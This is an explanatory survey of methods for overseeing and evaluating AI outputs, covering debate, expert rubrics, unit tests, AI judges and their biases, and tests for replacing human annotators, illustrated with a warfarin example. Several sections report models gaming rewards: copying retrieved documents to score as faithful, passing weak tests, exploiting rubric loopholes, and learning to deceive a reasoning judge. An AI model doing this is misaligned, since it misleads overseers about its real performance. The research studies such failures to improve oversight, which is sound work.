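An AI-written critique points out possible faults in an answer, such as a missing warning about bleeding, so that a person only has to check whether each one is real. Developers can also narrow the check by splitting the task, asking whether the dose is right, whether the named drugs interact and whether the source supports the claim, rather than whether a long answer is correct as a whole. Wen and colleagues list both methods as ways to assist evaluators, but note that most studies of such methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

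Recchia and colleagues tested a related method in which half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, designed to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right on 73% of the problems, compared with 74% for those without it, which is not a significant difference. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. This suggests that a model that can't identify the error in its answer may also direct people to the wrong parts of it.

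In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain: people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

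This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. But the person corrects the model only on questions they could have answered without it. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the advantage over the model disappears.

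The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. On general-knowledge questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and people were most accurate when they sent none. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories. People had no time to read the stories and could rarely know the answers already, so the gain on those questions needs another explanation.

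### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. If one says that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, the other has a reason to mention the risk of bleeding. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In an extended version of their 2025 paper, Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result.

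Debate has improved people's accuracy in several experiments, but not all. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The benefit was largest for participants who already held mainstream beliefs and presumably needed it least.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

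The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even changing answers at random would have raised its accuracy on average. It finished about 8 points above chance. Another group reached 63.0% accuracy after the debate, and a discussion among the participants then brought no further improvement. Combining individual answers, with more weight for confident people, gave 65.3%. Weaker AI models that judged debates showed no consistent improvement.

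Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text only they can read. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who just answered the question. Recchia and colleagues point out another weakness in the evidence. A real assistant is usually right, so accepting its answers works much better than accepting those of an adviser who is wrong half the time. They knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had done better than judges who just saw a leading model's own answer.

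Judging answers becomes harder as the gap in ability between models and their judges grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Judges who are right 58% of the time could still provide a useful training signal if their mistakes were random. But if the judges consistently favour the more persuasive debater, training will reward the same skill that misled Wen and colleagues' readers. Early results with AI judges show both possibilities. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task properly. In another, it made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the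 judge.

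## Rubrics and automatic checks written by experts

When a pharmacist compares two answers to the question about warfarin, the label covers only that pair. If the pharmacist instead writes down what a good answer must contain, a program or an AI judge can score every answer the model writes during training. The pharmacist can also spend an hour on the criteria and look things up, which a hurried annotator cannot do for each answer. But an oversight in the criteria affects every score.

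### Reference answers, automatic checks and rubrics

Reference answers, which give the ground truth, suit questions with one short right answer, such as a dose calculation or a multiple-choice exam question. Automatic checks suit tasks with exact requirements, such as a summary with a word limit or code that must pass unit tests (small test cases with known results). Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, suit answers that can be good in some respects and bad in others, such as medical advice or an essay. An AI judge usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

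Training on automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe it as a special case of rubric scoring in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can verify.

When a program can do the checking, it tends to be more dependable than an AI judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) created practice conversations for a small coding model and filtered them by whether other models could solve the task. The trained model averaged 34.0 on three coding benchmarks when they checked the solutions by running tests, and 25.0 when an AI judge compared the solutions with the correct ones. The untrained model averaged 21.0.

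Developers can also turn the rubric into a program. *ExecRubrics* (2026) does this so that people can inspect the exact rule behind each score, but warns that badly written rules can miss valid answers or reward superficial wording. For example, a program that only searched for the word "bleeding" would reject an answer that warned of haemorrhage and accept one that said bleeding was harmless.

### Scoring one answer

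Suppose the medical assistant replies: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding with warfarin. One low dose is safe, but ask your pharmacist before you take it, and ask whether paracetamol would suit you better." Clinicians have written a rubric with five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | Yes | 5 |
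| Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking it | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names warning signs of bleeding | 3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests asking about paracetamol instead | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| States that a low dose of ibuprofen is safe | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The total is 5 out of a possible 14, so the reward is 5/14, or 0.36. Without the false reassurance, it would be 11/14, or 0.79.

Gunjal and colleagues use a slightly different formula:

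reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

This formula doesn't work with negative weights. The weights above add up to 8, so an answer with 11 points would get a reward of 1.38. The team therefore words each pitfall as something to avoid and gives it a positive weight. If avoiding the false reassurance earns 6 points, the answer above scores 11/20, or 0.55, and the corrected version scores 17/20, or 0.85. But an empty answer now scores 6/20, or 0.30, because it contains no false reassurance.

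A criterion's wording also has to match the sign of its points. One example rubric in the paper gives −1 point to a criterion that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake. Taken literally, this would penalise answers that avoid the mistake. The slip did not affect the experiments, which used fixed positive weights, but it shows how easily a rubric writer can reverse a criterion by accident.

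To turn rewards into training, Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt and used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has only four answers, which score 11, 7, 5 and 1 out of 14 points. The average is 6 points and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the advantages are 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The answer with the false reassurance, which scored 5, becomes less likely even though its reward is positive.

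The team's medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Checking 16 answers per prompt would take about 2.4 million yes-or-no judgments for one pass through the data, far more than people could make. The team also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced better models overall, but makes a score harder to trace to particular criteria.

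### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to score AI answers in 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each answer meets. On criteria that physicians had also judged, GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians' ratings agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply the criteria, but it doesn't test whether the physicians chose the right ones.

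Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, a summary by the company where the team worked, gives a score of 0.2489 for training on an AI judge's simple rating and 0.3194 for training on rubrics, a relative gain of 28%. A later version of the paper has a more informative comparison, which varies who wrote the rubric and whether the judge or the rubric's author had a reference answer:

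| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's simple rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points over the simple rating, and adding both raised it by 12. So rubrics help, but part of the benefit comes from the knowledge in the reference answer.

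HealthBench favours this method because it also scores answers with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Training on science rubrics also brought a relative gain of up to 7% over the simple rating on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This gain was smaller than the one on HealthBench, but it is stronger evidence because the model couldn't have achieved it just by writing answers that appeal to a judge.

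### Can AI models write the rubrics?

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-written rubrics as a possible substitute in a particularly demanding case, where an AI agent tries to reproduce the experiments in a scientific paper. Each paper needs its own rubric, so the supply of experts limits the size of benchmarks such as PaperBench.

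In the HealthBench experiment, AI-written rubrics based on reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics. However, an average score can hide a rare but dangerous omission.

*RubricBench* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds a substantial gap between human-written and AI-written rubrics on difficult examples, some of which have misleading surface features. The experts wrote their rubrics from the instructions alone. This may help explain the different results, because a model writing criteria without a reference answer can only include what it already knows. A model that has never learned that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen would omit that interaction from both its answer and its rubric.

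*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models can write sensible criteria and apply them consistently, but that judgments vary between models. Scoring was also less reliable on factual tasks, where a medical rubric matters most. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics below a certain quality are harmful, so it would be risky to assume that any rubric is better than none.

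### What a rubric leaves out

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two ways in which a rubric can reward a bad answer. It can lack a criterion, such as one covering kidney disease, so that the corresponding error goes unchecked. It can also include a criterion, such as "discusses bleeding", that is so vague that a wrong answer can satisfy it.

Rubric writers find it hard to foresee every way an answer can go wrong, so it is reasonable to test a rubric by trying to cheat it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) did this with general rubrics meant for many prompts. An AI attacker read a criterion and wrote a response that satisfied its wording but defeated its purpose. A judge scored the response, and a separate model decided whether it was a cheat. The team then edited the criteria, for example by adding rules about what not to reward, which reduced the rate at which cheating responses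 received high scores from 46.4% to 36.0%.

More than a third of the attacks still worked. Agreement between judges hardly changed (alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519), so it would not have shown that the rubric had become harder to cheat. The rubrics with the highest agreement were also not the hardest to exploit. Judges, like human annotators, can agree because they all make the same mistake.

A model can also do well on a sound criterion at the expense of everything else. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models that answer questions from retrieved documents, using rewards that were quick-to-compute, word-based approximations of what AI judges assess, such as whether an answer is faithful to its documents. The models learned to copy the documents, which is perfectly faithful but often doesn't answer the question. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, accuracy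 was 0.51 before training and averaged 0.21 afterwards, counting only answers that the models stated themselves.

A formatting penalty meant to discourage gaming made the problem worse. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the outputs. When a model stated its answer before copying, it kept its accuracy, so the harm depends on whether copying replaces the answer.

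*Into the Unknown* (2026) has a good design for testing whether rubric writers anticipated what matters. AI agents write follow-ups to published papers, and a grader scores them with rubrics prepared before the scientists involved saw any AI-written paper. Each original paper's author then judges three of the follow-ups without knowing which agent wrote them. Comparing these judgments with the rubric scores can reveal faults that scientists notice only when they read a follow-up.

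### Tests that pass wrong code

Unit tests only check the cases that somebody chose, even though they seem safer than rubrics because a computer runs them. Suppose a function should report whether a list of medicines includes ibuprofen, and it is tested on one list containing only ibuprofen and another containing only paracetamol. A function that looks only at the first medicine would pass both tests but miss ibuprofen later in a list.

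*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two collections of coding tasks in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so repeating the task does not average out the error.

Zhang measured the effect on training with two copies of a small coding model. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about 3 per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then audited all 2,821 cases in which the first copy was rewarded for a program that failed the larger set, and confirmed that the code was wrong in about 48% of them. In some of the other cases the tests were at fault, so a larger set of tests also needs checking.

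The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did little measurable harm. On new tasks, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and Zhang put the statistical upper limit for the difference at 0.75 points. The share of rewarded errors did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This suggests that training rewarded existing errors rather than teaching the model new ones.

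One likely reason is that a program that happens to pass the tests for one task is useless for most others. Warmth or copying can raise the score on almost every prompt, so learning either one improves a model's overall score more. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training, since the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which deliberately planted systematic errors made training collapse.

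Finding weak tests before training takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted where errors would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers could use them to decide which tests an expert should examine first.

### Exploiting an AI judge

AI judges can reward answers that no program can check, but their weaknesses carry over into the reward. Researchers at Meta and Yale studied this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They used a large AI model as a "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained assistants to score well with the smaller judges.

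When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the assistants eventually received nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed with reward models. Larger judges delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

Rubrics also did not stop assistants from learning to exploit the judge they were trained against. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, which raised an untrained judge's agreement with it from 0.42 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and that of a judge already trained to imitate it from 0.88 to 0.90. High agreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate when a model is being trained to get high scores from it.

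With judges that reasoned before scoring, the assistants' scores from the gold-standard judge rose too. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these assistants, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what users asked. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred the assistant's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Without people reading the outputs, the team could easily have mistaken the higher scores for progress.

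Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that developers can predict which flaw in a judge a model will exploit first. A judge's false acceptance rate is not enough, because training can only reinforce an output that the model actually writes. The team therefore calculated:

exposure = (how often the model writes a given kind of bad output) × (how often the judge accepts it)

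In 12 training runs where the model exploited flaws, it always started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of those runs. When the team blocked one flaw, the model exploited another.

Exploitation occurred only on difficult prompts, and the GRPO formula helps explain why. If one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the rewarded answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If seven of the eight earn a reward of 1, each of them has an advantage of about 0.4. A bad output that fools the judge therefore has far more influence when the model rarely gets the right answer.

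Lyu and colleagues deliberately trained the models to produce bad outputs at low rates, and the runs without this preparation showed no exploitation, so these results don't show that exploitation is inevitable. Developers should test a judge on outputs from the model they are about to train, especially its answers to hard questions.

### When judges prefer AI writing

Li and colleagues at Meta tested whether AI judges can recognise expert writing. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the AI-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges scored the sections with standard AI-written rubrics instead, the AI-written section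 scored higher every time.

The rubrics probably made things worse because they listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could gain points by summarising the whole paper in every section, while the original author lost points for deliberately omitting details.

The team solved this by revising the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the AI-written ones. On five papers kept aside for testing, the experts' average score rose from 4.2 points below the AI's to 2.8 points above it. The revised rubrics reward choosing what belongs in a section over covering everything. Li and colleagues then used rubrics of this kind to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and its score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on a scale where the human originals score 10.

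The evidence from people is much thinner. In a blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and in another test they preferred its stories by 19 to 1. When Meta announced the work in September 2026, one of the researchers claimed to have solved the problem of "AI slop". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the claim rested on these 38 judgments. The 16-to-2 result is compatible with a true preference of anywhere from about 67% to 97%, and that range doesn't account for any bias from the judges having developed the method.

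More importantly, these tests compared two AI models, not an AI model with an expert. The team assumed that the published sections were better than the replacements and treated any judge that disagreed as wrong. That assumption is plausible for carefully selected papers, but the team didn't test it with a blind comparison by independent experts, so it is hard to tell how far the new rubrics measure quality rather than detect human authorship.

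The method also depends on the judge. Training raised the score for Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. The team attributes the small gain partly to a weak judge. Even with the revised rubrics, a smaller judge still rated AI-written stories and articles higher than the human ones.

### Where the human work has moved

Experts now do more of their work before training starts. *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025) describes Meta's *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-curated rubrics. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues use expert rubrics both to test models and to reward them. They work for Surge AI, which sells human-made data, so they have a commercial interest in expert labour being seen as valuable. They advise splitting criteria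 as finely as is practical and basing them on what the user intended.

Human direction still seems to improve decisions about what to measure. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to build benchmarks that would be hard for other AI agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the agent built alone. On two benchmarks about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the sources. Each benchmark had only ten tasks and the unaided agent chose a different topic, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

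Developers still need a second measure that played no part in training, and they need people to read outputs, particularly those with the highest scores. If a model exploits its judge in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one example. At 1%, the chance falls to 63%. The reader also has to be able to recognise the example. Anyone can see that a model has refused a harmless request, but it takes someone who knows about medicines to notice that a high-scoring answer on warfarin has left out kidney disease.

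## When an AI model can replace a human annotator

Specialists such as pharmacists can label only a limited number of answers in a day, while an AI model can label thousands. Developers therefore want to know when they can use the model's labels in place of a person's.

### How AI models label, compare and judge

An AI model labels an item by reading the instructions a human annotator would get, sometimes with a few solved examples, and returning a category or a score. Developers often let a cheap model do the first pass. Huang and colleagues did this to build their test of how chatbots treat users socially. A small model screened 3.2 million prompts from real conversations for replies that broke rules such as "no unsolicited flattery". Two stronger models then checked what was left and narrowed it to 1,047 candidates.

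AI models can also supply preference comparisons. Training on these is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic published the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and AI models apply it:

1. A model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
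2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt.
3. An AI model reads a principle and both answers, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

Suppose an AI model compares two answers using the principle that it should prefer the one less likely to lead a patient to combine medicines dangerously. It might assign 80% probability to the answer that warns about ibuprofen and 20% to the one that doesn't. People write the principles instead of comparing answers, but this principle only helps if the model can identify dangerous combinations. In Anthropic's original version of this method, AI models judged harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

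Finally, AI judges score or rank finished outputs, either to evaluate a model or to reward it during training.

### The argument for replacement

The usual case for replacing annotators goes like this:

1. Where no outside check exists, the labels of suitable people are the standard of correctness.
2. People disagree with one another, so it is unfair to expect a model to match them perfectly. The fair comparison is how often they match each other.
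3. The model agrees with people at least that often.
4. The model's disagreements with people do no more harm than people's disagreements with each other.
5. So developers lose nothing by using the model instead of another person.

It is easy to measure how often a model agrees with people. The argument for replacing a human annotator with a model also requires showing that the model's disagreements are as harmless as those between human annotators, which is much harder.

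In a study of challenged chatbots by Alnasser and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with an expert better overall (kappa 0.67) than two experts agreed with each other (0.58). On the label for whether a chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the experts. But in the smaller sample that both experts labelled, the judge matched their shared answer on this label only 44.9% of the time, so it was often wrong where people had no difficulty. Most of these errors concerned the degree of change, because the figure rose to 85.2% when the team only distinguished claims that were broadly kept from claims that were given up.

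### Errors that AI judges share

Majority voting works because people make partly independent mistakes, and AI models' mistakes are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also agree more than 33% of the time. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

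Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which shared its mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key itself was wrong. This is awkward for developers because their newest model is often the strongest one available.

A judge with a different design may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took 84 ratings on which Jev was confident but differed from the human label, and gave the same items to language models from three companies. The language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.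 Combining the judges into a jury did not significantly improve on the most accurate single judge.

Some of these "errors" may be faults in the human labels. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those. Most judges also tended to give lower scores than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

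Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect. Huang and colleagues found that their ranking of 26 chatbots hardly changed when they switched judges. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but the judges could still share a mistake.

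### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. It is easy to mismeasure, because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for confusing self-preference with a model's accurate recognition that its own answers are better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this by holding the answer fixed. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The measure of bias is:

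rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is 2. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows three of the eight judges.

| Judge | Rank bias | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
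|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also tended to rank them highly, so its bias was moderate. Qwen usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

Hiding the authors' names barely affects the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Removing the rubric didn't reduce it either. Familiar wording probably doesn't fully explain the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that are equally predictable to a judge, and still finds clear self-preference on coding tasks, though hardly any on HealthBench.

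The doctors' review of the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study is incomplete, so it is not yet clear whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. A model can also overrate its own answers without recognising its own style. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will write that answer and then approve it.

### Minority views and rare dangers

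A model that scores well on agreement can leave out a minority's view. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that, when agreement is measured as the share of matching labels, the best possible judge always predicts the majority's choice. If a fifth of people consistently object to something, a panel of five people will usually include at least one of them, but five copies of that judge will all give the majority's answer.

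An AI judge can also agree with people nearly all the time and still miss every case of a rare danger. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. The judge and the doctors agreed on whether the answer was correct in 93.4% of cases, but the judge approved 35 of the 357 answers (9.8%) that the doctors considered incorrect.

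The study provides weaker evidence on rarer failures. The assistant wrongly engaged with questions outside its remit only 33 times. The judge caught 28 of these, which is compatible with a true detection rate between 73% and 97%. The judge and the assistant used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors. Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge to help doctors and reject replacing them entirely.

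### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a formal test for deciding whether a model can stand in for an annotator:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model matches the remaining people better. A tie counts for both.
3. A statistical test determines whether the model's share of items is higher than the person's share minus a margin.
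4. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. With the 0.2 margin, if an expert does at least as well as the model on 90% of items, the test only needs evidence that the model does at least as well as the expert on more than 70%. This is a reasonable way to account for cost, but it is most lenient on expert work, where mistakes may matter most, so a medical developer should choose a smaller margin.

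Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label every item, which is unusual in large projects. In November 2026 a team that included its original designers published a successor without this requirement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, ask whether swapping one human label for the model's makes a panel agree less. Their test needs at least three human labels per item and works as follows:

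1. Draw a random sample of items from the test set, as large as the set itself. The same item can come up more than once.
2. For each item, draw three human labels at random. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of its labels with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Calculate the largest acceptable loss: margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
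5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
6. Repeat all of this 300 times. The model passes if the result of step 5 is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Suppose the human alpha is 0.60. The margin is 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04, so the mixed alpha may fall to 0.56. The model's agreement with a person can fall further, by roughly 0.06, because the model belongs to only two of the three pairs in a panel of three.

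Omar and colleagues chose the value 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 100 items, the test passed 88% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and under 5% of those that were less accurate.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%) with the default method, which was to reason before answering. They passed in 95 (47%) when the team counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, since a model that gets several attempts is more likely to pass by luck.

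Whether a model passed depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets, including one about hate speech and one about persuasion. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical model needed only 111.

The test worked well on one dataset of photographs that also had trusted answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

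### What a pass does not show

The test measures whether a model's labels agree with those of a group of people, so it cannot detect errors that the model shares with them. For example, the three annotators without medical training flagged ten crude errors in 100 answers but missed ten answers that called ibuprofen safe with warfarin. If they also made a few random slips, their alpha might be 0.90. A model that makes the same mistake about ibuprofen can pass, but one that correctly flags all 20 answers would lower the panel's alpha to about 0.66, far below the permitted 0.89, and fail.

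Passing the test also means little when human annotators hardly agree, because the margin grows as they disagree more. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, but several of their own datasets were below that level.

A model that passes overall may still fit one group of people badly. In a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the full pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latinx annotators, which the pooled result did not show. Thirteen tests give a model many chances to fail, so this finding needs repeating with more data.

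When a model replaces one of three human annotators, the other two can outvote it. Once the model labels alone, nobody corrects its mistakes, and another model trained on its scores can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Developers can also use an AI judge without assuming it is as good as a person. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses AI labels for most items, and uses a small random sample of human labels to measure and remove the AI's average error.

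Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs from the medical assistant. The developer draws another 200 outputs at random from the same source, and both the judge and clinicians label them. The judge passes 182 (91%) and the clinicians pass 170 (85%), so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high.

corrected pass rate = 90% − (91% − 85%) = 84%

The clinicians' labels alone would have given 85%. The corrected figure is one percentage point lower because the judge passed a slightly higher share of the 200 outputs than of the 10,000, which suggests the sample happened to be slightly better.

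The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree, as well as on the difference between their pass rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which in simpler notation is:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of outputs with only an AI label, and m is the number with human labels. Among those m outputs, d is the share on which the judge and the clinicians disagree, and b is the difference between their pass rates. Suppose the judge passed 16 outputs that the clinicians failed, and failed 4 that they passed. Then d is 20/200, or 0.10, and b is 12/200, or 0.06.

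1. The uncertainty from the AI labels is 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.000009.
2. The uncertainty from the correction is (0.10 − 0.0036) / 200 = 0.000482.
3. The square root of their sum is 0.0222. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points.

The pass rate is therefore 84%, give or take 4.3 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so a million more AI labels would hardly reduce it. Halving the margin would take about 800 human labels in total.

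The benefit over human labels alone is modest here. The 200 labels from clinicians would have given a margin of 4.9 points on their own, so adding the 10,000 AI labels helped about as much as adding 60 more human labels would have. The benefit is larger with a better judge. At the disagreement rate from the Mayo Clinic study, 200 labels from doctors and 10,000 AI labels would give a margin of about 3.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the doctors' labels alone.

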